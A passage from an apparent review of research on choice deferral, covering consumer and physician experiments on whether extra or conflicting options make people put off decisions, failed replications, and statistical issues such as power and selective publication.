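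The finding also strengthens the case that students failed to return Tversky and Shafir's questionnaire because they procrastinated. The students were offered only one task, so conflict was low, and Dhar and Nowlis would not expect a deadline to help.

### Painful trade-offs

Dhar used products such as shavers and cordless phones, where giving up a feature like a trimmer causes little distress. In her 1998 article, *Choosing to avoid*, the psychologist Mary Frances Luce reports two experiments on whether people use inaction to escape trade-offs they find distressing.

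Luce's *Decision Making as Coping* (2005) describes an experiment in which participants imagined choosing among four cars. A car that was good in one respect was generally poor in others. For some participants, the descriptions covered features such as routine handling and the sound system. For others, Luce replaced those two features with the occupants' chance of surviving an accident and the pollution the car caused. She had used a pretest to choose sets of features that were about equally important to people. The second set had more potential to upset them because it touched on goals they valued more highly.

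Half of the participants chose a car. The other half imagined that they had tentatively chosen one of the four and could keep it or switch. Luce told this second group that the other three cars had only just become available, so the participants had not turned them down earlier, and that they could switch without penalty. The tentatively chosen car was identical to one of the cars the first half saw.

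| | Handling and sound system | Survival and pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the car when it had no label | 43% | 43% |
| Chose the car when it was their tentative choice | 55% | 87% |
| Negative emotion when no car had a label (1 to 5) | 1.76 | 2.53 |
| Negative emotion when one car was their tentative choice (1 to 5) | 1.71 | 1.79 |

When the car had no label, 43% of participants chose it, whichever features they saw. When it was labeled as their tentative choice, 87% chose it if the features concerned lives and pollution. If the features were handling and sound, 55% chose it, an increase that was not statistically significant. Emotion ratings followed the same pattern. The distressing features made people feel worse, except when they could stay with a car they had already picked, and the relief was among those who did stay.

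Luce concludes that people keep what they have because it spares them from openly weighing safety against other things they want. They don't seem to do it to save effort, since choosing the tentative car was associated with longer response times. In the second experiment, she measured emotion before telling participants that one car was their tentative choice, and those who felt worse at that point were more likely to keep it. That order makes it harder to argue that the emotion only reflected a choice they had already made.

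Keeping the tentative car is a mild form of deferral, though not by Gerasimou's standard, because participants who kept it ended up with a specific car. The emotion was also modest, with even the highest rating, 2.53, below the middle of the scale, as one might expect when nobody is really buying a car. Luce suggests that effects would be stronger in real decisions with more at stake. Her example is a cancer patient who stays with the treatment first chosen, even after a possibly better one becomes available, because comparing them means weighing years of life against pain or disfigurement.

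Her results complicate Dhar's claim that trade-offs do not matter. Both of her groups faced substantial trade-offs between features of about equal importance, and only the emotional content differed. Dhar could reply that the cars in the survival group happened to be closer in overall appeal. The identical 43% in the two unlabeled groups is no evidence of that, although the share choosing one car is a poor measure of how close each person found all four. The simplest way to reconcile the two sets of findings is that the number and size of the trade-offs matter little for ordinary products, but a trade-off that is painful to think about can stop people from choosing.

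Bad feelings do not always make people defer, however. In *Attention, Attitudes and Action* (2016), people who felt fear unrelated to the choice were more likely to choose something when they could defer. So distress seems to lead to deferral in Luce's experiments because it comes from the options themselves, and deferring is a way to avoid it.

### Importance and overall appeal

Luce held the importance of the features constant, but the importance of the decision as a whole also affects deferral. In *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015) found in seven experiments that people defer important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when deferring brings no material benefit and costs them money. This held whether or not the options conflicted, except when one option was clearly the best. The exception fits Dhar's view that an obvious winner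 makes it easy to commit, but the main finding does not, since it means that people may put off a decision simply because it feels like one that deserves more time.

How good the options are overall may matter more than how close they are in value. *Decide To Defer*, a 2023 conference poster, reports that its 45 participants deferred more when the options were similar to one another, but that a low average value was the strongest predictor of deferral. The sample was small, and 28 of the participants deferred on fewer than about a fifth of the decisions.

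Dhar's figures also support this. In Study 5, the share of students who chose nothing when shown a single option ranged from 8% for the Friday night to 50% for the college applicants. That 42-point difference comes only from what was on offer, and it is more than twice the 18-point increase from adding a second good option.

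## Do the findings hold up when the experiments are repeated?

In the early experiments, adding a second good option typically raised deferral by 11 to 28 percentage points, but most of the groups had only 40 to 120 people. Ioannis Evangelidis, Jonathan Levav and Itamar Simonson ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total for *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*. They conclude that the results "cast doubt on the replicability of prior research" and that more research is needed to find a robust link between deferral and the decision conflict that experimenters try to create.

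Simonson also co-wrote *Reason-based choice*, the 1993 paper that explained deferral by the lack of a reason to choose, so the doubts come partly from someone who helped to develop that explanation. The three researchers still use reasons to explain other choices. In 2023, when the replications appeared, they also reported nineteen studies of what happens when a menu gains an option that is worse than all the others. More people then chose the expensive, high-quality option over the cheap one. The researchers think the poor option gives people a reason to choose either of the others, and that people then give priority to the reasons for quality. Unlike the 40 replications, these studies are about which option people choose, not whether they choose one at all.

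### The three comparisons

Evangelidis and his colleagues retested three findings. Each compares a menu that should cause a lot of conflict with one that should cause less.

| Menu with more conflict | Menu with less conflict | Who reported more deferral with more conflict | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good options, each better in some respect | One good option | Tversky and Shafir; Dhar | The number of options |
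| Two good options, each better in some respect | Two options, one of them dominated | Tversky and Shafir | A dominated option can make the other look better |
| Several options with difficult trade-offs | Several options with easier trade-offs | Luce | What the features are about |

The last column helps in interpreting a failed replication. If people defer equally often with one option and with two, conflict may have no effect, or something else about the larger menu may be hiding its effect.

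Some of the replications were direct, repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. Others were conceptual, testing the same idea in a different way. When a direct replication fails, the original result may have been a fluke, or the old materials may no longer work. When a conceptual replication with new materials fails, outdated materials cannot be the reason, but the new ones may not have caused any conflict. Failures of both kinds are harder to blame on the materials than failures of either kind alone.

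### What 40 replications can detect

The replications averaged about 670 participants, or roughly 334 per group if split into two equal groups. The CD-player experiment had about 122 per group in its comparison between one good player and two. The table shows how group size affects a study's ability to detect a rise in waiting, starting from the 34% who waited when only the Sony was on sale. A study "detects" a rise if chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

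| True rise in waiting when a second good option is added | Chance that a study the size of the CD sale detects it | Chance that an average replication detects it | Successes to expect in 40 replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 48% | 89% | 35 or 36 |
| 6 points | 16% | 36% | 14 or 15 |
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1 |

Even if the true effect was as large as Tversky and Shafir reported, their study had only a 50% chance of detecting it. An average replication would have had almost a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

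Evangelidis and colleagues would not have written that their results cast doubt on earlier work if they had seen 35 successes in 40 attempts. The replications are therefore hard to reconcile with a general effect of about 12 points. They fit better with a much smaller effect, an effect that appears only for certain products, or no effect. Their conclusion leaves all three possibilities open, since they call for further research and do not claim that conflict never makes people defer.

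### When a second option makes people buy

A second option can also make people more willing to buy, which complicates the comparison between one option and two. *Single-Option Aversion* (Mochon, 2013) reports that people want to search more when they face only one option, so they may choose a product more often when a competitor is next to it.

His best-known experiment was about DVD players, and two second-hand accounts agree that few people bought a player shown alone. Convertize's *Single-option Aversion definition*, a marketing explainer, says 9% of people would buy a Sony player shown alone. Hoffeld's *Single-Option Aversion*, a summary for salespeople, says about 10% bought the single player, but when there were two brands, 34% bought the first player and 32% the second.

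Mochon found that people were more likely to buy when a second player was added, but Tversky and Shafir found the opposite in the CD sale, where the share of students who bought something fell from 66% to 54% when the good Aiwa was offered alongside the Sony. Mochon's result is also a problem for value maximization. The first player's share roughly tripled when the second was added, which violates regularity, the principle that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

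Mochon finds that the effect depends on shoppers' desire to search. Someone who has seen only one DVD player may feel that she has not shopped around yet, and a second player may be enough to satisfy her. Another sensible explanation is that shoppers learn from the second player what a DVD player normally costs and can see that the first is fairly priced, but Mochon concludes from his studies that this information does not drive the effect.

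Single-option aversion and conflict could cancel each other out. Suppose adding a second good player makes 12 people in 100 wait because they can't decide between the two, and makes another 12 buy because they no longer feel they should look further. The same number of people would wait with one player as with two, although the second player changed what 24 people did. A replication that counted only how many people waited would show no effect.

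Whether adding an option raises or lowers deferral probably depends on how many people defer when they see only one. If 90% turn down a single DVD player, adding another can raise that share by at most 10 points but could lower it by as many as 90. In the CD sale only 34% waited, which left plenty of room for an increase. The share may have been low because a deep discount that ended the same day gave students little reason to look elsewhere.

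However, single-option aversion cannot explain all the doubts that Evangelidis and his colleagues raise. When one group sees two good options and another sees a good option and a dominated one, neither should feel that it has not shopped around, because both have two options. The same is true of Luce's comparison between difficult and easier trade-offs. In the pen study, the students had one chance to swap their $1.50 and could not look elsewhere. If Mochon is right that single-option aversion depends on the wish to search, repeating that study would show the effect of conflict with little interference from the aversion.

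Mochon's finding is also relevant to Gerasimou's models of deferral. In his power logit, a person offered a single option always takes it, so people defer only when they have options to compare. He justifies this with the example of a patient who learns that only one treatment can cure her life-threatening disease. She has nothing to gain by waiting, so one would expect her to accept at once. The assumption is less plausible for a shopper looking at one DVD player, who can go to another shop.

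### Why the early results may have been too large

Small studies miss many real effects and overestimate the ones they find. With about 122 people per group, a gap has to be about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true rise was 6 points, any significant rise found in a study of that size would be at least about twice the true one. The pen study had only 40 students per group, so the gap had to be about 21 points.

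This skews the average when researchers and journals leave out results that are not statistically significant, because the disappointing results no longer balance the lucky ones. Evangelidis and colleagues, who also reexamined the published data, cite the papers that introduced p-curve, a method for testing whether such selection alone could explain a set of published results.

The method uses p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. If a second good option has no effect and only significant results are published, the published p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with about one in five below 0.01. If the effect is real and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, about three in four of the significant p-values should be below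 0.01. Researchers can therefore look for evidence of a real effect in the published p-values without knowing how many studies went unpublished.

In Tversky and Shafir's experiments, the difference in how many people chose to wait with the good Aiwa rather than the inferior one has a p-value of about 0.004. The pen result has a p-value of about 0.01, and the difference in waiting between the Sony alone and the two good players has one just above 0.05. A p-curve needs many studies to be informative, so these three values are far too few to reach a verdict.

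Related research shows signs of selective publication. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, a 2023 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), examines the relation between avoiding decisions and regretting them. The results leaned toward a stronger relation, as would be expected if weaker results had gone unpublished. About 30% of them also fell outside the 99% interval around the average. The researchers suggest that unpublished studies may explain this too, though real differences between the experiments would have the same effect. None of the usable studies was about choice deferral, so the evidence is indirect.

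The choice of products may also exaggerate the effect. Tversky and Shafir's CD result comes from one Sony and two Aiwas, and the pen result from one Zebra and one pair of Pilots. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), Uri Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Evangelidis argue that psychologists usually choose their materials unsystematically and do not document how. An accidental feature of the materials can then produce the result. Researchers who report only an average across several products are also unlikely to notice when one odd product is responsible.

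Selecting which products to report can make a chance result look like a real effect. Suppose a researcher tries out twenty pairs of products, showing one product from each pair to 100 people and both to another 100. If each person has a 34% chance of waiting, whether they see one product or both, the largest rise in the share who wait will typically be about 12 percentage points by chance alone. If the researcher then writes up only that pair, the article will report an effect as large as the one in the CD sale. This calculation is not evidence that Tversky and Shafir chose their products this way, but readers cannot rule it out when an article does not describe the selection.

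Simonsohn and his co-authors propose two remedies. The first, which they call Mix-and-Match, is to sort the possible materials into types and sample from each type by a procedure that others can repeat. For deferral, a researcher might sort apartments by rent and distance from campus and draw pairs from the list instead of hand-picking two that look like a hard choice. The second is to plot the result for each set of materials next to the variation that chance alone would produce. If some pairs raise deferral by much more than chance would explain and others do not raise it at all, the researcher learns that the effect is real but limited, which an average would have hidden.

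### Could the replications have missed a real effect?

Direct replications reuse old materials, and people may no longer react to those materials as they did in 1992. Shafir has made this argument about another of his findings. In 1993, he asked some participants which of two parents should get custody of a child and others which parent should be denied it. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had strong advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and clear drawbacks, such as a lot of work-related travel. If rejecting is the opposite of choosing, the percentage who chose a parent and the percentage who rejected that parent should add up to 100. For Parent B they added up to 119. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, and Parent B had more of both.

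Two later projects that used the original wording, one of them with thousands of people in several countries, did not find this pattern. In response, Shafir and Cheek asked people to rate the parents' attributes from −5 (highly negative) to 5 (highly positive) (*Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, 2024). "Average working hours", which Shafir had treated as neutral, now scored about 2. "Lots of work-related travel" was rated neutral in late 2017 and negative in 2022, perhaps because of the pandemic. Parent A, who was meant to be unremarkable, had become attractive.

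Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions with attributes that had the right ratings and gave them to 552 and 564 people. The percentages for the parent with strengths and weaknesses added up to 128 in one version and 119 in the other. The researchers had also failed to reproduce the 1993 result when they ran the original wording in 2021.

This evidence concerns choosing and rejecting, not deferral, so it can't show that Tversky and Shafir's materials went wrong in the same way, but it suggests how they might have. A $99 CD player creates conflict only for people who want one. Suppose 60% of participants today would never buy one, and the rest behave exactly as the students did in 1992. Adding the good Aiwa would then raise the share who wait from about 74% to about 78%. A study would need about 1,240 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, almost four times as many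 as an average replication had.

Shafir and Cheek's remedy would be easy to apply to deferral. Before the experiment, a separate group could rate how attractive each product is and say whether they would take it if it were the only one. The researcher would keep only pairs in which both products are good enough to buy and about equally attractive. Dhar had students rate his products this way in 1997.

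The argument about dated materials does not apply to conceptual replications that use current products. It also risks making the theory untestable if its defenders raise it only after a replication fails, since almost any material changes meaning in thirty years. Shafir and Cheek avoid part of this problem because they registered their prediction in advance and then found the predicted result. Anyone who thinks old products explain the failed deferral replications would need to do the same.

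Another possible reason is where the participants came from. Tversky and Shafir's subjects were mostly students, while the 40 experiments, with 26,703 participants, must have relied heavily on online panels. People paid a small sum to take a survey may not care enough about an imaginary stereo to feel torn. If a quarter of them answer at random, a true gap of 12 points shrinks to 9.

Careless answering by online participants is unlikely to be the main explanation for the replication results. Random answers make an effect smaller but do not remove it, and the replications had samples large enough to make up for some carelessness. Shafir and Cheek also used online participants, and they reproduced a pattern that depends on people weighing reasons for and against each option. Deferral itself also seems to be measurable in large studies. Evangelidis and the marketing researcher Manissa Gunadi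 ran six preregistered experiments with 5,713 participants on how a product's past prices affect the decision to put off buying it. (In a preregistered study, researchers record their predictions and methods before they collect data.) Gunadi and Evangelidis argue that people are more likely to wait after a price has gone up than after it has come down, particularly after a single large change. Some of the purchases were hypothetical and others were real.

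That research may also help explain why the CD sale is hard to reproduce. How much a discount encourages people to buy depends on how they expect the price to change, and participants today have no idea what will happen to the price of a CD player.

### Which options lose buyers when people can choose none

Evangelidis has also retested a related claim. In 2003, Dhar and Simonson proposed that letting people choose nothing takes more buyers from compromise options, which lie between two extremes, and from options that are average on everything than from other options.

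They link this to conflict. Someone who has to buy a laptop but cannot decide between a cheap, slow one and an expensive, fast one may settle for one in the middle. If she can also leave without a laptop, she no longer needs the middle one to avoid that decision. But people who know what they want pick the same laptop in both cases.

Suppose that 30% of people who must choose pick the cheap laptop, 40% the middle one and 30% the fast one. The researcher then adds a no-choice option, which 20% of people take. If it draws the same proportion of people from each laptop, the shares become 24%, 32% and 24%. If everyone who takes it would otherwise have picked the middle laptop, the shares become 30%, 20% and 30%, and the most popular laptop becomes the least popular.

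In a commentary due to appear in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, Evangelidis reports nine preregistered replications of Dhar and Simonson's studies. The results support only some of the original hypotheses. Across the replications, the no-choice option did not systematically draw buyers from particular options. Evangelidis concludes that the conditions under which the original effects occur reliably are still unclear.

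The result removes a piece of indirect evidence for conflict. If many people choose nothing because they are torn, the options that torn people settle for should lose the most when choosing nothing becomes possible. These options do not systematically lose the most, which suggests that many people who choose nothing have other reasons, such as not liking anything on the menu. The standard logit also predicts this result, since in that model the ratio between the shares of any two laptops stays the same whether or not people can choose none. Gerasimou keeps this assumption for the options themselves and lets only the value of choosing nothing vary with the menu, so the nine replications are evidence against Dhar and Simonson's claim but not against his models.

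Whether the findings hold up matters to market researchers who use conjoint analysis, in which they ask people to choose between invented products and estimate from the answers how much each feature is worth. Hung, Kurz and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining the no-choice option in conjoint analysis*, explain that these surveys include a no-choice option in case respondents prefer something that is not on the list and would rather keep their money. This treats choosing nothing as a judgment about value, so if some respondents choose nothing because they are undecided, researchers will mistake their indecision for a sign that the products are too expensive or too poor.

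### What defenders of the finding rely on now

Shafir does not appear to have published a reply to the 2023 paper, and Tversky died in 1996. The replications have had little visible effect on the literature so far. By July 2026, Scopus listed eight citations of *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*.

Gerasimou calls it well established that people avoid hard choices, citing a study of doctors and six other works. Evangelidis and his co-authors have retested three of the six, those by Tversky and Shafir, by Dhar, and by Dhar and Simonson. The claim now depends more on the other three and the study of doctors. One of the three works not retested is Bhatia and Mullett's experiment with films, which Gerasimou reanalyses with his own models. He uses each participant's ratings of the films to predict when that person will choose none of them.

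In the experiments that failed to replicate, the researcher picks two products hoping they will be hard to choose between, but many participants may not find them so. A student who cares only about price, for example, will take the cheap CD player without hesitation. Ratings, by contrast, show which films are close for a particular person, though not whether the closeness causes the deferral. Someone who gives two films similar ratings may have no strong feelings about films in general and be happy to skip both.

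Simonson still connects deferral with the lack of a preference. In their review *The feeling of preference*, Sela and Simonson (2025) describe people's feeling that they have a preference, or ought to be able to form one, which can arise before they have looked at any of the options. People with this feeling treat a choice as a way to express what they like, while those without it are more likely to hedge or defer.

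If that is correct, hesitation depends partly on the person as well as the options, and adding a second CD player may have little effect on someone who already feels sure of her taste in stereos. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure how sure people feel of their tastes before showing them the products, then check whether adding a good option raises deferral mainly among those who feel unsure.

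## Do doctors and other professionals act less when offered more options?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online participants choosing for themselves. Doctors have reasons to do better, since they choose between treatments every working day, know the drugs, and can harm patients by needlessly putting off a decision. In three studies since 1995, researchers gave doctors nearly the same case of a patient with a painful hip. When a second drug was available, doctors in Ontario prescribed less often, doctors in Indiana about as often, and doctors across the United States more often.

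### The farmer with the painful hip

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, mailed short cases to three groups of professionals. Each case had a basic version with two options and an expanded version that added a third, and the versions were assigned at random. Of the family doctors they wrote to in Ontario, 77% replied, giving 287 responses.

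The patient was a 67-year-old farmer with osteoarthritis of the right hip. Drugs had not helped him, so his doctor was referring him to a surgeon for a possible hip replacement. The referral would go ahead regardless, but the doctor then had to decide whether to start a new drug as well. In the basic version, she found one drug he had not yet tried and could start it or start nothing. In the expanded version, she found two similar untried drugs, ibuprofen and piroxicam, and could start either one or neither.

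The share of doctors who started a drug fell from 72% when one was available to 53% when two were. If the two groups were about the same size, the data are compatible with a true fall of 8 to 30 points. The share who started nothing rose from 28% to 47%, which violates regularity. Under the standard logit model, adding a second drug as good as the first should have lowered that share to about 16%.

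None of the options in the hip case cancelled the referral to a surgeon, and most doctors in both groups prescribed a drug. Adding a second drug affected only whether the farmer had something new to take while he waited. Ariely's (2008) well-known TED talk, *Are We In Control Of Our Own Decisions?*, misdescribes the case. He said the doctors could either pull the patient back to try a drug or let him have his hip replaced, and that most of those with two drugs to choose from let the operation go ahead. Altinger and colleagues describe the case correctly but report that 47% chose an alternative with one drug and 28% with two. Those figures are the shares of doctors who started no new drug, and they are reversed: it was 28% with one drug and 47% with two.

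The correct version is a better example of deferral than Ariely's. In Ariely's version, surgery is an existing plan that a doctor can compare with the drugs, so staying with it would not be deferral by the standard of Gerasimou, who still cites the 1995 result. In the real case, a doctor who started no drug had chosen none of the drugs on offer and could still prescribe one later.

The doctor may also have had a sensible reason to hold off. If she was unsure which of two drugs suited the farmer, she could leave that choice to the surgeon, but with only one drug there was no such choice to leave. This is still deferral caused by difficulty in choosing, but the farmer would only go a few weeks without a drug that might not have worked.

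### Surgeons and legislators

Redelmeier and Shafir also wrote to neurologists and neurosurgeons connected with a large trial of carotid surgery, an operation on an artery in the neck, and 352 replied. A 1995 Stanford University News Service press release, *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, outlines the case they presented. Operating rooms were temporarily in short supply, and the doctors had to decide which patients should have priority. Half chose between two patients and half among three.

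Redelmeier and Shafir report a discrepancy similar to the one among family doctors, but it was probably not deferral, since these doctors had to put one patient first. They conclude that extra options push people towards the status quo or towards "a distinctive option", and presumably the second effect applies here. When two of the three patients are much alike, a doctor will find it hard to justify putting one of them ahead of the other, and easier to justify choosing the patient who differs from both. If that patient's share rises when the third patient is added, the choices violate regularity even though no doctor has deferred a decision.

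The third group was members of Ontario's provincial parliament, who read about health spending and decided whether to close a hospital. Those who had a second hospital to consider were more likely to close neither. Only 41 legislators replied, about a third of those contacted. With some 20 people per version, chance would often produce a gap of 20 percentage points, and a gap would have to reach about 30 to be statistically significant. The added option may also have been informative, because a legislator who learns that a second hospital is a candidate for closure may start to doubt that the first is the obvious one to close.

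Redelmeier suggested in the press release that competing proposals had helped defeat health care reform in the US Congress the year before by making the status quo more prominent. That is a guess about a single event with many other possible causes. He and Shafir were more careful in their article, describing such psychological factors as "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions". They noted that many cases are straightforward and that doctors can consult colleagues, patients and the medical literature before choosing.

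Redelmeier also proposed a remedy: after reaching a decision, a doctor should identify her second choice and check that the first is better. In the farmer's case, a doctor who has decided not to start a drug might name ibuprofen as her second choice. She then has to ask whether no drug is better than ibuprofen. Doctors faced the same question in the basic version, and 72% of them preferred the drug.

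### Doctors who supervise students

Roswarski and Murray (2006) mailed the hip case to 314 primary and emergency care doctors affiliated with the Indiana University Medical Center, and report 192 replies in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*. Roswarski counts 190 physicians in *Human decision-making in medicine*, the dissertation the article is based on.

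With one drug available, 54.5% of the doctors prescribed it, and with two available, 56.0% prescribed one of them. A study of this size had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one Redelmeier and Shafir reported in Ontario. Its data are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in prescribing to a 16-point rise, so a true fall of about 10 points, roughly half the Ontario figure, would fit both studies.

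Roswarski and Murray then looked for doctors who behaved like those in Ontario, and found them among those who did not supervise medical students.

| Share who started no drug | One drug available | Two drugs available |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who supervised students | 49.3% | 37% |
| Doctors who did not | 33.3% | 63% |

They propose that supervision protects doctors from the bias because doctors learn from teaching, partly by having to think explicitly about how they decide. Roswarski's dissertation adds that the hours spent supervising mattered, and that their effect depended on the doctor's experience.

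The overall percentages imply that about three quarters of the doctors supervised students. That leaves roughly 25 non-supervising doctors for each version, so the 30-point rise among them is about eight people. The contrast between supervising and non-supervising doctors is more impressive than the rise itself, since a rough calculation suggests that chance would produce one so large only about once in a hundred tries. But Roswarski and Murray also examined experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education, and looking at many characteristics makes it more likely that one will show a striking contrast by chance.

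The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Simonson's finding that people who expect to justify a choice rely more on reasons. A doctor used to explaining her decisions to students might find it harder to pick one of two similar drugs without a reason. The Indiana doctors were also not resistant to every bias. In another of Roswarski's cases, their choices for patients with hemophilia shifted with the wording of the outcomes, much as students' choices did. In a case about lung cancer treatment, the wording influenced psychology students but not the doctors.

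### The trial with 402 doctors

Altinger and her colleagues ran their trial online in May 2024. They recruited primary care doctors in the United States through the survey company Qualtrics, paid them about $22 each and assigned 451 of them at random to two groups. They dropped 49 who had rushed or failed attention checks, almost the same number from each group. That left 402 doctors. In each of two cases, 200 of them saw one alternative to the existing plan and 202 saw several.

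The first case was an updated version of the farmer's. The patient had hip osteoarthritis, walked daily, saw a physiotherapist, and had stopped taking one anti-inflammatory drug because it did not help enough. Doctors could keep the existing plan, which was to refer the patient to a surgeon without a new drug, or make the same referral and also start another anti-inflammatory. The first group could add one particular drug, and the second group could add either of two.

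In the second case, a patient with chronic low back pain had received a three-day supply of the opioid oxycodone two weeks earlier for a flare-up, and now asked for more. When the doctor began the order, an alert in the record system suggested an anti-inflammatory instead. The doctor could continue with the opioid or switch. The first group saw one anti-inflammatory in the alert, and the second saw two, three or four.

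To make the drugs equally good, Altinger and colleagues used only anti-inflammatories with similar risks, benefits and dosing schedules, and randomly selected the ones each doctor saw from a longer list. They told the doctors to assume that all options cost the same and that there was no single right answer. They also wrote both cases so that keeping the existing plan would be reasonable.

Doctors who saw one alternative chose it in 176 of 400 decisions (44.0%). Those who saw several chose one of them in 251 of 404 (62.1%). After adjusting for each doctor making two decisions, the researchers estimate that offering several alternatives instead of one multiplied the odds of leaving the existing plan by 1.9. (The odds are the number of decisions to leave divided by the number to stay.) The 95% interval runs from 1.09 to 3.30, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

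The share of doctors who added a drug in the hip case rose from 57.5% to 67.8%, and the share who gave up the opioid in the back-pain case rose from 30.5% to 56.4%. The researchers found no further increase beyond two alternatives, but only 67 or 68 doctors saw each of the longer menus. The table compares the doctors' choices with the logit's predictions, which start from the 30.5% and assume that every drug has the same value.

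| Anti-inflammatories in the alert | Doctors | Switched to one | Logit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 30.5% | – |
| 2 | 67 | 55.2% | 47% |
| 3 | 68 | 58.8% | 57% |
| 4 | 67 | 55.2% | 64% |

The observed shares look flat while the predicted ones rise, but the groups are too small to distinguish the two patterns, since each observed share could easily be 12 points off. The trial therefore gives little support to the "sweet spot" idea in RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025), a reprinted press release.

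### Why several alternatives might help

The result is consistent with value maximization. A doctor may dislike the one anti-inflammatory in the alert, perhaps because an earlier patient reacted badly to it, but accept another, like parent 4 in the bookstore, who wants only encyclopedia B. A doctor who sees two drugs is therefore more likely to see one she is willing to prescribe. Altinger and colleagues say that preferences are unlikely to explain their findings because they drew the drugs at random, but the random draw only ensures that neither group sees better drugs on average.

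The researchers suggest another explanation, that doctors sorted the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else. A longer list of anti-inflammatories would then make that group more prominent, and doctors might read it as a recommendation. The researchers cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which primary care doctors chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when those treatments were grouped on a single line and the preferred treatments were listed separately. If this explanation is right, the doctors learned something from the number of drugs, and regularity need not hold.

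Single-option aversion might also have contributed, since switching in the back-pain case almost doubled when the alert contained a second drug. But Mochon attributes the aversion to people's wish to search for other options, which these doctors had no way to do.

Careless answers cannot explain the whole result. Someone who clicks at random picks an alternative half the time when there is one and two thirds of the time when there are two. The hip figures are fairly close to those rates, but the back-pain figures are not. If every doctor had clicked at random in the back-pain case, about 50% of those who saw one alternative would have switched, not 30.5%, and adding a second alternative would have raised that share by about 17 points, not 25.

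Women made up 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw several. Random assignment would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials, which raises a question about how well the assignment worked. But the imbalance does not overturn the result. Even if men and women had differed by 20 percentage points in how often they left the existing plan, it would have created a gap of only 3 or 4 points between the groups.

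The sample may also be less typical than the researchers believe. Half of the doctors said they spent no more than half of their working hours in clinical practice, and 71% said they taught medical students for at least six hours a week. According to Roswarski and Murray's theory, doctors who teach that much should be largely immune to the bias the trial was designed to detect.

### What differs between the studies

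The three versions of the hip case and the back-pain case line up as follows.

| | Ontario, 1995 | Indiana, 2006 | US trial, hip | US trial, back pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 287 | 192 | 402 | 402 |
| Default | Referral, no new drug | Referral, no new drug | Referral, no new drug | Another opioid prescription |
| Taking an alternative meant | Adding a drug | Adding a drug | Adding a drug | Replacing a drug |
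| Added options | A second similar drug | A second similar drug | A second matched drug | One to three more matched drugs |
| Took a drug when there was one | 72% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 30.5% |
| Took a drug when there were more | 53% | 56.0% | 67.8% | 56.4% |

The default cannot explain why the hip results disagree, because it was the same in all three versions of the case. Prescribing fell by 19 points in one, barely changed in another and rose by 10 in the third. Altinger and colleagues suggest that one possible reason for their different result is that every option in the 1995 case included a referral, but so did every option in their own hip case. They did change the default in the back-pain case, to continuing with an opioid. A doctor can compare that treatment with an anti-inflammatory on pain relief and risk, so staying with it is not deferral in Gerasimou's sense. The trial's largest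 effect came from this case, even though it provides the least evidence about choosing nothing.

The difference between starting a treatment and changing one can't explain why the three hip cases differed either, because all three were about starting a drug. It may help explain why so few doctors left the existing plan in the back-pain case when they saw one alternative. Leaving the plan meant refusing something the patient had asked for, which may have been easier for doctors who had several drugs to offer instead.

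The added options differed more between the two studies than the short descriptions suggest. Redelmeier and Shafir's two drugs were similar, but ibuprofen is usually taken several times a day and piroxicam once, so doctors had to weigh that difference. They also had to work out the dose and schedule themselves. Altinger and colleagues specified both, evened out the risks and benefits, and told doctors there was no right answer. They wanted to isolate the effect of the number of alternatives, but these changes also removed most of the decision conflict, since a doctor who sees no difference between two drugs can pick either, as Dhar's shopper does with two cans of Coke.

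This is the most promising explanation of why the 1995 and 2025 results point in opposite directions, but the Indiana study counts against it. Roswarski and Murray kept the original case, with two similar drugs, and found no drop in prescribing. So either something else differed between Ontario and Indiana, or the true effect was smaller than the 19 points Redelmeier and Shafir found. The second possibility requires no special assumptions about either group of doctors, and it is consistent with the large replications with consumers.

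Medical opinion may also have shifted. In the hip case, 72% of doctors prescribed the single drug in 1995, but only 54.5% and 57.5% did in the later studies. Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors now know more about the best care for hip osteoarthritis. When more doctors turn down a single drug, adding a second can change more minds, as with Mochon's DVD players. Across the table's four columns, studies where fewer doctors prescribed the single drug tend to show larger gains from adding more. But some of that pattern is arithmetic, because if the doctors in a one-drug group happen to be reluctant prescribers, the figure for one drug looks low and the gain from adding a second looks large.

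Chance cannot explain the difference between the 1995 and 2025 hip results, because the two changes are 29 points apart and their margins of error do not overlap. The studies also recruited doctors differently. Most Ontario family doctors who received the 1995 survey returned it by mail. Altinger and colleagues could not find out how many doctors Qualtrics had invited to the 2025 survey, so nobody knows how selective their sample was.

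The 1995 article had been cited 622 times by November 2025, according to *More options, more action*, a post by Collins (2025), one of the trial's co-authors. Altinger and colleagues interpret the article as implying that decision-support systems should limit the options they show, but they recommend that alerts list several good alternatives.

Some reports of the trial claim more than that. RheumNow's press release describes record systems that steer doctors towards "less invasive treatments", and Medical Economics' *‘Choice overload’ may not apply to physicians, new study suggests* (2025) says that doctors in the hip case chose between a surgery referral and a different drug. In fact, as in 1995, they could not avoid the referral. The researchers measured what doctors said they would do in two cases, not how any patient fared.

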